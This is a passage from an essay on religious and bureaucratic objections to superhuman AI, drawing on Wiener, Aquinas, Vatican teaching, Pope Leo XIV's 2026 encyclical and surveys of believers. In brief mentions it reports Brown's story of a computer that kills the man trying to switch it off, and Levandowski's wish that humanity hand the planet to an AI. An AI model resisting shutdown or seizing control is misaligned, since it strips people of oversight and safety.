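This argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it shifts the concern to harm done to the creature. A happy artificial person would answer LaChat's objection, but not the objection that making one is presumptuous in itself. Anyone who holds that view still has to say how an engineer differs from a parent. One difference, LaChat suggests, is that evolution has largely settled how human children come into the world, while a machine's makers choose deliberately. But parents who screen embryos choose too, and the difference may shrink as they choose more.

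Wiener thought the fault lay in how people use such machines. He wrote that two hundred years earlier, the Inquisition would have condemned anyone who claimed to make machines that learn or reproduce. He compared their sin to the Black Mass, in which sorcerers misuse bread that a priest has consecrated. Sorcerers and believers agree that the bread has real power for good, and the sin is to use that power for private ends. Wiener considered it legitimate curiosity to study how to make automata, but sorcery to use them for selfish profit or nuclear war.

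### A machine that knows nearly everything

Biblical writers mocked idols as useless. Psalm 115 says they have mouths but cannot speak. Isaiah describes a man who burns half a log to cook his dinner, then carves the other half into an idol and prays to it. This criticism would not apply to a superhuman machine, which would answer, often correctly. A believer would need a different reason not to consult it as people consult God.

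People pray for guidance partly because they believe God knows more than they do and can do more. A superhuman machine would also know more and might be able to do more, and it would reply at once. The fear is that people may therefore turn to the machine and give it the trust and obedience they owe to God. Most of this is a prediction about behaviour, which an atheist could accept. The only religious claim is that people owe this trust and obedience to God.

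In Fredric Brown's science-fiction short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that now there is, and kills the man who tries to switch it off. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, finds the same worry throughout the television series *Star Trek* (1966–1969). In one episode, a computer called Landru has ruled a docile society for thousands of years. In another, villagers feed and serve Vaal, a machine that controls the weather. Hipple observes that the series treats any will that people cannot easily dispute as a god. He describes the series as mildly sceptical of organised religion, so these stories are not evidence of what believers feared.

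The machines in these stories also rule mainly by force. Brown's computer proves its divinity with a bolt of lightning, and Vaal uses lightning against intruders. A believer could reply that villagers who obey out of fear are not worshipping anything. An oracle has no such weapon, so people would consult it because its answers helped them, and they might come to depend on it without feeling that they had changed their religion.

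### Finite and infinite knowledge

Wiener began *God and Golem, Inc.* by treating knowledge, power and worship as facts that anyone can study without first accepting a theology. He thought discussions of religion went wrong when people talked only of omniscience, omnipotence and the one God. His example was the old puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift, where either answer seems to limit God's power.

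Wiener traced the trouble to the idea of infinity. Infinity divided by infinity has no fixed value. If *x* and *y* both grow without limit, *x*/*y* is 1 when *y* equals *x*, but tends to 0 when *y* equals *x*². He concluded that "omnipotence" and "omniscience" express reverence and are "merely loose ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge".

If that is right, God and the machine differ only in degree, and a machine that kept learning might in principle catch up. Wilks (2020), a computer scientist, said in a lecture that the World Wide Web is already moving towards "knowing everything", though it does not really know what it knows. Dorobantu reports Wilks's bolder suggestion that, because finite numbers, however large, are enough to describe the observable universe, a God who ran it by computation would only need to be big enough, not infinite, and its inhabitants could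 not tell the difference.

The classical theologians would have rejected the shared scale. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work became central to Catholic thought, held that God does not reason from one thing to the next, and that God's knowledge is the cause of things. A machine learns about a world that already exists. However many truths it learns, infinitely many remain, so it never gets closer to knowing them all. Wiener's examples show that people should not do careless arithmetic with infinity, but they do not refute this argument, since mathematicians routinely reason about infinite quantities without contradiction.

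The classical distinction therefore refutes the claim that a machine could become God. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that a machine could take God's place in people's lives, because nobody asks an adviser infinitely many questions. Wiener remarked that an omniscient being would find chess and checkers trivial, because it would know the best move in every position. In 2007 computer scientists at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program can play from the start without ever losing, so even an omniscient player could do no better than draw with it. Chess remains unsolved, but programs still beat every human player, and a machine likewise only has to know more than a human adviser to replace one.

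Even a very knowledgeable machine could not predict its own behaviour. Furse (1986) points out in *The Theology of Robots* that a computer can simulate its own behaviour, but the simulation takes at least ten times as long as the behaviour itself. A large machine could predict a small one, but perhaps only God could predict the largest. A believer could therefore point to something that God would know and the machine would not, though few people would stop consulting the machine for that reason.

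### A game the creator can lose

Wiener used the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, Milton's poem about Satan's rebellion, to ask whether a creator can lose to its own creation. In both, the Devil plays a game against God for human souls. Orthodox Jews and Christians hold that God created the Devil, since otherwise there would be two rival powers in the universe. Wiener argued that if God is omnipotent and omniscient, the game is a sham and the Devil is a fool to play, but if the contest is real, God is less than omnipotent and may well lose.

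Wiener's example of a human creator who lost to his own creation was Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After each game or series of games, it adjusted the weights according to which positions had led to wins. It began to beat Samuel after about a day of practice, though he could beat it again once he had improved his own play. Critics said that Samuel had built in all the program's cleverness. Wiener answered that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he would have had no trouble defeating it.

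The program shows that people can make something better than themselves at a task, so making a machine does not guarantee human authority over it. It shows nothing about God unless God is a limited creator, as Samuel was. In *God and Gamesmanship*, Struckmeyer (1971) suggests that God might lose in the sense that some of God's wishes, such as the wish that everyone should repent, are not fulfilled. He cites the Catholic writer Friedrich von Hügel, who thought that anyone who accepts the doctrine of Hell already admits that God's will does not wholly triumph. A believer can reply that God chose to leave people free and is no weaker for it, whereas people who lose to their own machines usually can't say that they chose to allow it.

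### Worship, obedience and conscience

The "gadget worshipers" in Wiener's book are engineers and managers who admire the machine for being free of human limitations but do not think it is divine. Wiener suspected that they also wanted to shift responsibility for dangerous decisions away from themselves. He compared them to castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and to an army that gives a firing squad some blank cartridges. He expected the official who launched the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. An atheist can object to this abdication of responsibility as strongly as a believer can.

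He also doubted that such people would get what they wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation when a factory accident kills their son. Wiener thought learning machines would be equally literal. A machine told to win a war game would do so even if that meant destroying its own side, unless its programmers had made survival part of the definition of victory. Consulting such a machine therefore differs from praying to God, whom believers trust to refuse a foolish request.

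Some people might prefer a machine that judged what they ought to have asked for. LaChat considers the moral theory that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the relevant facts, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, and is free of bias and disturbing passions. LaChat notes that these are traditional attributes of God. A machine might have most of them to a greater degree than any human judge. He thinks empathy is the most difficult of these for a machine, but sees no reason why it could not have empathy in principle.

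If God's moral authority were only that of an ideal observer, a good enough machine would share it. Many believers would say that God has a claim on them for other reasons, above all because he made them. The Bible gives some support to both views. When Job complains of his suffering, God asks him where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. The question appeals to God's much greater knowledge and power, but also to his having made the world, which no machine could have done.

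The objection has little force against believing a machine about medicine or engineering, where people already believe experts without offending God. Worship in the full sense also seems unlikely to be the usual problem. The difficult cases are those in which someone stops consulting their conscience and instead asks a machine what they ought to do and does it, even if they don't think the machine holy. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions. Hipple recounts that people who knew it was a program asked to talk to it in private and insisted that it understood them.

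Wiener himself advised giving people what is theirs and the computer what belongs to it. He thought this equally far from gadget worship and from the view of anyone who "sees only blasphemy" in mechanical aids to thought. The rule is sensible for engineers, but he adapted it from Jesus's saying about what belongs to Caesar and what belongs to God, and his version assigns nothing to God.

### Christians who accepted thinking machines

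In the early 1960s the psychologist Neville Moray wrote *Cybernetics: Machines with Intelligence* for a series on faith published by the Catholic firm Burns and Oates. He argued that people could build machines that learn, reproduce and evolve, and that a machine might be substantially cleverer than its designer. He saw no conflict with Christian teaching about the soul or free will. But he also held that human beings are unique because a machine cannot be aware of itself. This belief allowed him to accept the superhuman machine calmly, although it does not settle what people should do when the machine disagrees with them.

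Furse, a Christian who worked in artificial intelligence, believed that machines could have minds in the full sense. He took free will to mean making decisions for one's own reasons. He argued that if a friend could predict everything Furse would do but never told him, Furse would still experience his choices as free, and that a machine could be in the same position. He wondered whether some of the hostility to robots was sibling rivalry, a fear that robots, like a younger brother, would supplant humanity in God's love.

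He thought robots could sin if they knew what they were doing, chose it freely and knew it was wrong. If a robot asked for a Bible, he thought a Christian should fetch one. Since Christians consider their faith reasonable, they should expect a reasonable robot to want to join them, though it would need God's grace. He thought God might wish to save robots too, since Aquinas taught that all creation is directed towards God. Such a robot would be a fellow believer with no claim to God's place, however much it knew.

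Furse also proposed building computer models of people widely regarded as saints and testing how they behaved in simulated situations. Dorobantu, a theologian who welcomes the study of AI, calls this naive. Programmers would need either an exact theory of holiness or millions of correctly labelled examples of holy behaviour. People would never agree on the labels, and if they could, they would not need a machine to explain holiness. Labelling is less of an obstacle now that language models learn from ordinary text, but people still disagree about which behaviour is holy. Dorobantu adds that machines will reflect the moral failings of the people who make them. Moral guidance from a model of a saint would come largely from its makers and the writers it had learned from.

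### East Asian, Islamic and Jewish positions

The idea that a machine might usurp God's place assumes that God is separate from the world and has no equals. Metzler and Lewis (2008), in *Ethical Views, Religious Views, and Acceptance of Robotic Applications*, quote Japanese roboticists who start from other assumptions. Masahiro Mori, a practising Buddhist, wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* that people gain dignity by recognising in robots the same Buddha-nature they have themselves, and that the relationship between people and machines is not one of master and slave. Norihiro Hagita said that humanoid robots are more welcome in Japan partly because Shinto teaches that all things contain gods. Metzler and Lewis contrast these views with that of the Christian theologian Paul Tillich, who feared that people who turn nature into mere things become things themselves.

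Mori's view removes much of the complaint about usurpation, but it leaves open when people should follow a machine's advice. Buddhists might answer that question in different ways. In the Kalama Sutta, an early discourse, the Buddha tells his listeners not to accept a teaching merely because a respected teacher holds it. Pure Land Buddhists, who are numerous in Japan, rely on the Buddha Amida rather than their own powers for salvation, and might have reason to ask what else people are relying on. Metzler and Lewis warn that beliefs vary so much within a tradition that someone's affiliation is a poor guide to what they think.

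Muslims have strong grounds for objecting to a rival to God, because associating anything with God is the gravest sin in Islam. The Qur'an accuses some Jews and Christians of taking their rabbis and monks as lords. In a report that al-Tirmidhi collected in the ninth century, a convert from Christianity protests that people did not worship these men. Muhammad replies that they accepted whatever the men permitted or forbade, and that this was their worship. Scholars have disputed the report's reliability, but on this reading, someone could make an idol of a machine without bowing to it, by letting it decide what is right and wrong.

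But Muslims have also long had ways of consulting people who know more. A mufti gives legal opinions that, unlike a judge's rulings, courts don't have to enforce, so a machine in the mufti's role would be an oracle without practical authority. Twelver Shia believers who are not jurists follow the rulings of a senior jurist. Many of their scholars say he should be the most learned one available, which comes close to basing authority on knowing better. But they also require him to be a just man, and a machine would not meet that requirement by being learned.

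Islamic sources also support more than one view of making minds. In the Qur'an, Jesus shapes a bird from clay and it comes alive by God's permission. According to a well-known saying of Muhammad, God will challenge image-makers on the Day of Judgement to give life to what they have made.

In a Talmudic story about consulting God directly, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues over whether a certain oven can become ritually impure. He works several miracles to prove his point, and then a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies, quoting Deuteronomy, that the law "is not in heaven". Another rabbi explains that God already gave the law at Sinai, and that it requires them to follow the majority. When someone later asks the prophet Elijah how God reacted, he says that God laughed and said, "My children have defeated me."

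In this story the creator loses to his creatures and is pleased. The rabbis deny that knowing the answer gives the voice the authority to decide, though they do not dispute that it knows. If their argument holds against a voice from heaven, it holds more easily against a machine. Elsewhere in the Talmud, however, a heavenly voice says that the law follows Hillel in a long dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai, and the rabbis accept its ruling.

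## What religious bodies and believers have done

In 1951, Turing predicted religious opposition but named no church that had objected. By late 2026, churches had published long documents on artificial intelligence, and psychologists had tested how believers respond to it. The documents show what religious leaders teach, but their followers may act differently. Surveys and experiments give better evidence of what believers do, though most record only what people say about themselves.

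### The Vatican on idols and responsibility

In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI approved by Pope Francis. The note does not object to building intelligent machines. It treats human skill as a gift from God and technology as a way for people to work with God in perfecting creation. It also denies that the machines think. Some researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence, a single system that could do any task the human mind can do, but the note holds that even this would only perform functions.

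The note calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. It quotes the psalm about idols that cannot speak, and concludes that AI may be more seductive than those idols because it speaks, or at least seems to. The note adds that AI makes mistakes and that people create it, train it on human writing and keep it running with their labour, so anyone who worships it is really worshipping humanity.

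This is a reasonable argument against worshipping a machine but a weak one against consulting it, since a machine that learned from human writing could still be right more often than any human. The note also quotes the Book of Wisdom's claim that a man is better than the idol he makes because he has life and it never has. That would remain true however much a machine knew, but it doesn't settle whether to take the machine's advice.

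The note takes a stronger position on delegated decisions. It says that only a person can be a moral agent, because only a person chooses freely and accepts the consequences. People who use AI for a task and follow its results therefore remain responsible for the power they have delegated. The note warns them not to depend too much on AI to make decisions, and quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". It also repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

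The argument that people remain responsible for their decisions does not weaken as machines improve, unlike an appeal to human accuracy. A doctor who follows a machine's correct advice is as responsible as one who works alone. For the same reason, the argument leaves people free to follow the machine nearly all the time. The only abdication it rules out is blaming the machine afterwards.

The Vatican also objects to who controls AI. A few powerful companies own the main systems, and the note says these companies could use them to manipulate consciences and elections. The note says the danger to humanity's survival deserves serious attention, but calls misuse by malicious people the more immediate concern.

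### Pope Leo's call for a slowdown

Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV named AI as one of the biggest challenges facing humanity. A year later he set up a study group on AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope creates group to study artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. On 25 May 2026 he presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). An encyclical is a papal letter to the Church and one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching.

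Pope Leo grants that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, and that they bring real benefits. But he denies that they have experiences, have a moral conscience or understand what they produce. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* reports that he does not want people to see AI "as a force antagonistic to humanity". He asks governments to regulate AI, protect workers whose jobs are at risk and leave every decision about weapons to humans.

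Pope Leo also wants AI development to slow down. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that Leo was talking about a pause long before the public argument over one in September 2026. That month President Trump called the fear of AI going rogue a hoax. Leo responded while speaking to reporters on a flight home from France, according to Boston 25 News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He said that he was not in a panic and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He added that a Vatican commission was looking for ways to stop AI from "destroying humanity or removing humanity from the conversation".

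Pope Leo XIV objects to building the most powerful machines, at least at the present speed, mostly for reasons of safety and power. TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, an Italian news report, quotes him asking whether people will be able to control such machines and regretting that machines already make decisions about human life. He also worries that large companies own the tools and that states struggle to control those companies. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

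An atheist could share all of these reasons. Leo does not accuse engineers of usurping God's power to make minds. His 2026 warning against relying on AI as an oracle, cited in the psychology paper *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the religious objection.

Turing's comparison with Galileo fits this record badly. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference, traces the Vatican's talks with technology companies back nearly a decade. In September 2026 several AI companies were, like the pope, asking for a slowdown. The Vatican also uses AI, and in February 2026 it began working with a language company to offer people at Mass live AI translation.

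Some Catholics have objected to a machine holding clerical rank. Zheng and colleagues recount that the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and, after a public backlash, removed the title within two days. The complaint was about the machine's claim to an office, and it could go on answering questions about the faith. The online backlash does not show how many Catholics shared the complaint.

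### Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist responses

In April 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities. This alarmed them no more than the Univac had alarmed *Christianity Today*, because they held that God alone creates life and that no machine could take that role. But they objected to obeying AI, denying that people can hand their moral accountability to it and saying that it does not deserve hope, worship or love.

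Some religious leaders have since gone further and opposed building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on its development. The signatories included Johnnie Moore, an evangelical pastor, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the Vatican on AI. Under the statement's terms, the ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Someone who believed that only God may make minds could not accept those terms, because on that view scientific agreement and public support would not make the work permissible.

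Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist leaders have mostly spoken through a joint text, the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life first signed it in 2020, alongside Microsoft and IBM. Representatives of Judaism and Islam signed in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions, including Buddhism, signed at Hiroshima in July 2024. The signatories call on the people who design and run AI systems to make them transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. A dozen faiths and two computer companies were unlikely to agree to condemn building the machines, so the text is poor evidence of what any one faith would say on its own.

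In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism in America approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on autonomous machines that covers, among other things, who is responsible for what they do. Muslims have had to decide whether a machine can act as a mufti. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched an automated service in 2019 that answered questions about prayer. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious opinions, devoted its August 2025 international conference to training muftis in the age of AI, and its leaders have held that AI can assist a mufti but not replace one. These authorities disagree about how much to use such machines, but none of them treats building one as an offence.

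### Accepting a machine's recommendation

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported that people prompted to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations about films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. If believers feared that machines would displace God, the prompt should have made them warier of a machine's advice. The finding came from eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that human advisers make mistakes. They also reported a matching pattern in data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers.

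The finding has not replicated well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the results under *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In the first four experiments, the correlation (*r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one) was 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 would mean that thinking about God accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers.

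Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argued that the effect depends on how well participants do the task meant to bring God to mind and on what they already thought of AI. Both are possible, but an effect that appears only among people who take the task seriously is hard to test fairly, because those people may differ from the rest in other ways. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so they weakened the original claim but did not disprove it.

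Even a solid result would have had little bearing on the religious objection, because a believer who lets a program choose a mutual fund has not given it anything that belongs to God.

### Machines in the pulpit

Several religious groups have used robots in worship. In 2017 a Lutheran church in Wittenberg installed a robot that reads blessings in five languages. Since 2019 a robot called Mindar, made to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto more than 400 years old. Jackson, Yam and colleagues used Mindar to test whether a machine can have a preacher's authority (*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*).

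According to one theory, people find preachers more convincing when they act on what they teach. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats one. Similarly, clergy who fast or remain celibate show that they believe their teachings, because the sacrifice would otherwise be pointless. A robot gives up nothing, so its sermon should be less convincing than a human's, even if every word is the same.

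In the first study, assistants surveyed 398 visitors as they left the temple, some after hearing Mindar and others after hearing a human priest. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could give any of it to the temple. The visitors had not been randomly assigned to a preacher, and the two sermons differed, so a second study randomly assigned people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear the same sermon from either a robot or a human. In the third study, which was online, 274 American Christians read a sermon, and half were told that an advanced AI program had written it (Medical Xpress, 2023).

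In all three studies people found the machine less credible, and the researchers linked this to lower religious commitment, measured partly by donations. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the four statements in the credibility scale was that the preacher "believes the message of the sermon", and most people would deny that of a robot whatever they thought of the sermon. Still, the donations and the random assignment in Singapore make it hard to dismiss the finding as an effect of the scale's wording.

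It also counts against the idea that authority comes from superior knowledge. Mindar can recite its sermon perfectly, but it has no life that anyone could take as an example, and neither would a cleverer robot. Priests may therefore be harder to replace as preachers than as sources of answers.

### Automation and the decline of religion

Machines might weaken religion even if they don't preach or give advice. People have long asked gods and shamans for help with illness, weather and harvests. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that people turn to religion less for such help where machines seem able to provide it. Their paper combines four studies of people over time with one experiment.

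| Where | People studied | Measure of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | More than 2 million | Industrial robots in use | Religion's importance fell about 3% a decade where robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare |
| 110 American metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | More than 1 million | Growth in industrial robots | It fell about 3% a decade where growth was high, with no clear change where it was low |
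| New Zealand, 2009–2020 | 69,021 | Importance of programming in a person's job | The odds of believing in God were 45% lower for people one standard deviation above average in exposure |
| A factory in Indonesia, over three weeks | 238 employees, mostly Muslim | Contact with AI at work | More contact went with lower religiosity afterwards (*r* = −0.24) |
| Experiment | 1,400 | Reading about three advances in AI, or three in other sciences | Those who read about AI reported less religious conviction, by 0.71 points on the rating scale |

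The researchers controlled for other factors, including wealth, mobile phones and electricity when comparing countries, and income, age and politics in New Zealand. The pattern appears in several religions and on several continents, which makes coincidence unlikely. But the measures of exposure are crude, because people don't consult welding robots and many people who wrote programs for a living in 2009 never worked with AI.

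The New Zealand figure also compares different people, and programmers may have been less religious before they became programmers. A better test is whether the same person loses faith after moving into such work. Among 5,542 people who answered at least six rounds of the survey, the odds of believing in God fell by only about 2% as a person's exposure rose. Immediately after reading, participants in the experiment said whether each advance had strengthened or weakened their conviction, so any change they reported may not have lasted.

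If the explanation is right, the religious objection is partly right too, because machines would be displacing God from some people's lives by leaving them with less to pray for. This would happen without anyone worshipping or obeying the machines.

In further surveys, Jackson and colleagues found religious people less favourable to automation than non-religious people, both worldwide and in the United States, even after allowing for their attitudes to science. Of the research findings, this is the closest to the resistance Turing forecast. The researchers could not tell whether religious people disliked automation because it threatened them, or whether people who liked it had already become less religious. They also thought religion might last as a source of moral guidance, because people generally dislike letting machines make moral decisions.

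### Asking a machine what is right

Zheng and colleagues tested whether religious people avoid machines on moral questions. They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, with samples balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The main question was how often people asked an AI chatbot for moral advice, from never to at least once a day. The researchers also asked participants how religious they considered themselves, and how often they prayed and attended services.

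The more religious people were, the more often they asked chatbots. The correlation with self-described religiousness was 0.21 in the first survey and 0.27 in the second. With prayer and attendance it was 0.31 and 0.33. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. It is moderate, since even the highest correlation explains only about 11% of the variation between people.

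The most likely explanation is that religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often. The researchers asked how often people used 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this accounted for most of the link between religion and asking chatbots. The link was also stronger among people who had easy access to other advisers, so believers do not seem to turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to ask.

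The second explanation is more worrying for clergy. People who prayed and attended services more were also more likely to call chatbots trusted authorities on morals. In the first survey this held after controlling for age, politics and other factors, but in the second the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. General respect for authority did not help explain who trusted chatbots on morals once the researchers considered the other factors together.

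Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaire. People reported prayer, attendance and advice-seeking on the same scale, and someone who tends to pick high numbers would pick them throughout. Most participants who named a faith were Christians. Each survey included only four Muslims, four Jews and three Buddhists, so the results provide almost no evidence about those religions.

Asking a chatbot for advice is also different from obeying it. A Christian who consults a chatbot, a sister and a friend before deciding is using the machine as an oracle and has not given up any authority over the decision. But these surveys are evidence against the simple prediction that religious people would stay away from AI. The Vatican warned against turning to AI for meaning in January 2025, and in the same year the Americans who prayed most were the most likely to ask it about right and wrong.

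People may treat questions about God differently from questions about conduct. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 73% of American adults said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. That figure includes both believers and unbelievers, who might give the same answer for different reasons.

### Worshipping a machine

A few people have welcomed the machine as a god, though much talk of this kind is light-hearted. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Singler (2020) studied tweets by people who used that phrase when a social media site had shown them something they liked or an app had offered them good work. One traveller used it after finding an empty row of seats on a long flight. Singler thinks such jokes show that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways, and that technical progress does not simply drive religion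 out. The tweets are good evidence of how people talk, but people can use the phrase without believing that an algorithm can hear them.

Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer who worked on driverless cars at Google and later Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. According to its papers, its purpose was to develop and promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He told *Wired* in 2017 that the machine would not cause lightning or hurricanes, but if something was a billion times smarter than the smartest human, "what else are you going to call it?"

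Like Wiener, Levandowski assumed that God differs from people only in degree. He went further than most of the advocates whom believers feared. He expected people to hand control of the planet to the machine, and wanted them to do so peacefully in the hope that it would treat them as respected elders. He concluded that the machine's greater knowledge gave it a right to rule, but offered little argument for this beyond his expectation that it would end up in control anyway.

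The church held no regular services, and Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the legal defence fund of the civil rights organisation NAACP. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were interested. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI figures showing that 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by early 2026.

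## Why officials might fear an unregimented society, and why others feared the reverse

Levandowski wanted people to peacefully hand control of the planet to a machine. Officials now exercise much of that control by assessing taxes, issuing permits and deciding who gets a pension. The bureaucratic objection is that superhuman machines would dissolve the order these officials administer. No official of the 1940s or 1950s seems to have published the reasoning behind this fear. Parts of that reasoning appear in the sociology of bureaucracy and in the writings of people who wanted the machines.

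The opposite fear, that computers would help governments regiment everyone more tightly, is much easier to find in print. A Dominican friar warned of this in 1948, before France had a computer.

### How the end of work would loosen regimentation

The reasoning behind the bureaucratic objection begins with work and runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people have to work for a living, and a job gives them fixed hours, a rank and a record of earnings.
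2. Officials govern people largely through their jobs and through the scarce things they need.
3. Superhuman machines produce what people need, so people no longer have to work.
4. Officials then have less to do, because there are fewer jobs and shortages to administer.
5. They also lose a means of discipline, because people who cannot lose their livelihood have less reason to obey.

The first two steps describe mid-twentieth-century government fairly well. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States began making employers deduct income tax from wages, which let tax offices reach millions of people through their jobs. The German sociologist Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, noted that a worker accepts a job by free contract but then comes under the employer's authority. He thought modern society could not function without officials, because most people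 do not own what they work with and depend on discipline and training. He made an exception for groups such as peasants, who still had their own means of subsistence. If machines gave everyone a secure living, the whole population might become like those peasants.

British food rationing shows what can happen to officials when a shortage ends. From the war until 1954, people had to register with particular shops and hand over coupons for basic foods. A year after rationing ended, the government merged the Ministry of Food into the Ministry of Agriculture. But officials elsewhere had plenty to do by then, including running the new National Health Service. The end of one shortage did not leave the British unregimented, and step 4 depends on nearly all shortages ending.

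Step 3 comes from Good's 1959 remark that people would no longer need to work. In the same passage, which lukeprog reprints, Good wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He did not mention governments, but the outcome in which officials have nothing left to administer would presumably be the utopia.

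Arthur C. Clarke, who had audited pensions for the Board of Education before the war, described a society without work in more detail. In the Playboy essay he took up the science writer Nigel Calder's idea that people invented work along with farming and must now "disinvent" it. Clarke thought that well before the late twenty-first century, most people's talents would be as hard to sell as their muscle power. A few jobs, such as gardening and fishing, would remain, though trained apes might take even those. He expected a much smaller population, probably nomadic, living in self-contained homes that could move anywhere on Earth within about a day.

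A census or tax office would find such people hard to keep track of, but Clarke was more worried about boredom. He thought it would replace war and hunger as humanity's greatest enemy, and he looked to education for the remedy. In the best-known study of a community without work, people became apathetic, not unruly as an official might expect. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, in the early 1930s. The villagers had lost the timetable that work had given them. They had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics, and many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day.

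The villagers were also poor, and could lose their unemployment relief if they took casual work, so an office still had power over them even though they had no jobs. People with a secure income might be livelier and harder to govern.

This reasoning is weakest on Clarke's basic income, because an office would have to pay it, and to pay it fairly would need to know who is alive, who has emigrated and who has already claimed. Clarke also mentioned Frederik Pohl's story "The Midas Plague", in which automatic factories make so much that people get into trouble for not using up their quota of goods. Clarke imagined a law requiring people to wear out a suit every week. He did not take the idea very seriously, but it shows that a society could be thoroughly regimented even when nobody needs to produce anything. People who live on a state payment depend on whoever can stop it, whereas peasants can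 ignore officials to some extent because they grow their own food.

Officials may fear an unregimented society out of concern for the public rather than for their own jobs. Weber noticed that officials tend to care about the welfare of the people under them and usually express this care by making more rules. Such an official might sincerely believe that nobody could get children vaccinated or trace the source of an epidemic without registers and timetables. A superhuman machine might do both better, but the official would have to trust it to do them, and to continue after the registers were gone.

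### Officials' knowledge and secrets

Even if people kept working, officials could lose power by losing their advantage in knowledge. *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) reprints Weber's list of the features of modern officialdom. Rules fix the duties of each office, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Trained people do the work full-time and keep written files on it. This was historically unusual, since the rulers of great empires gave their most important business to companions and servants, whose powers were not exactly defined.

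Weber summarized bureaucracy as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Officials get technical knowledge from their training, learn facts on the job, and have files that nobody else can see. Weber thought they kept official secrets partly to increase their power. He also thought that a trained permanent official usually gets his way against a cabinet minister in the long run, because the minister is not a specialist.

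Officials have power over ministers because they are better informed, and a superhuman machine could gain power over officials in the same way. Their training would stop being an advantage once the public could consult the machine, because anyone could get a better answer about tax law from it than from the tax office. Their files would protect them for longer, but only until the machine had read them. It could then draw on all the files, while an official has time to read only a few. Secrecy would then protect only the facts that officials had kept out of the files, and the machine might work out some of those from other evidence.

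How much this weakens officials depends on who has the machine. Suppose a country has a million taxpayers and 50 tax inspectors, who each check 400 returns a year. Together they check 20,000 returns, or 2%, so a taxpayer can expect a check about once in 50 years. If the tax office gets a machine that can check every return, each taxpayer faces a check every year, even though the rules stay the same.

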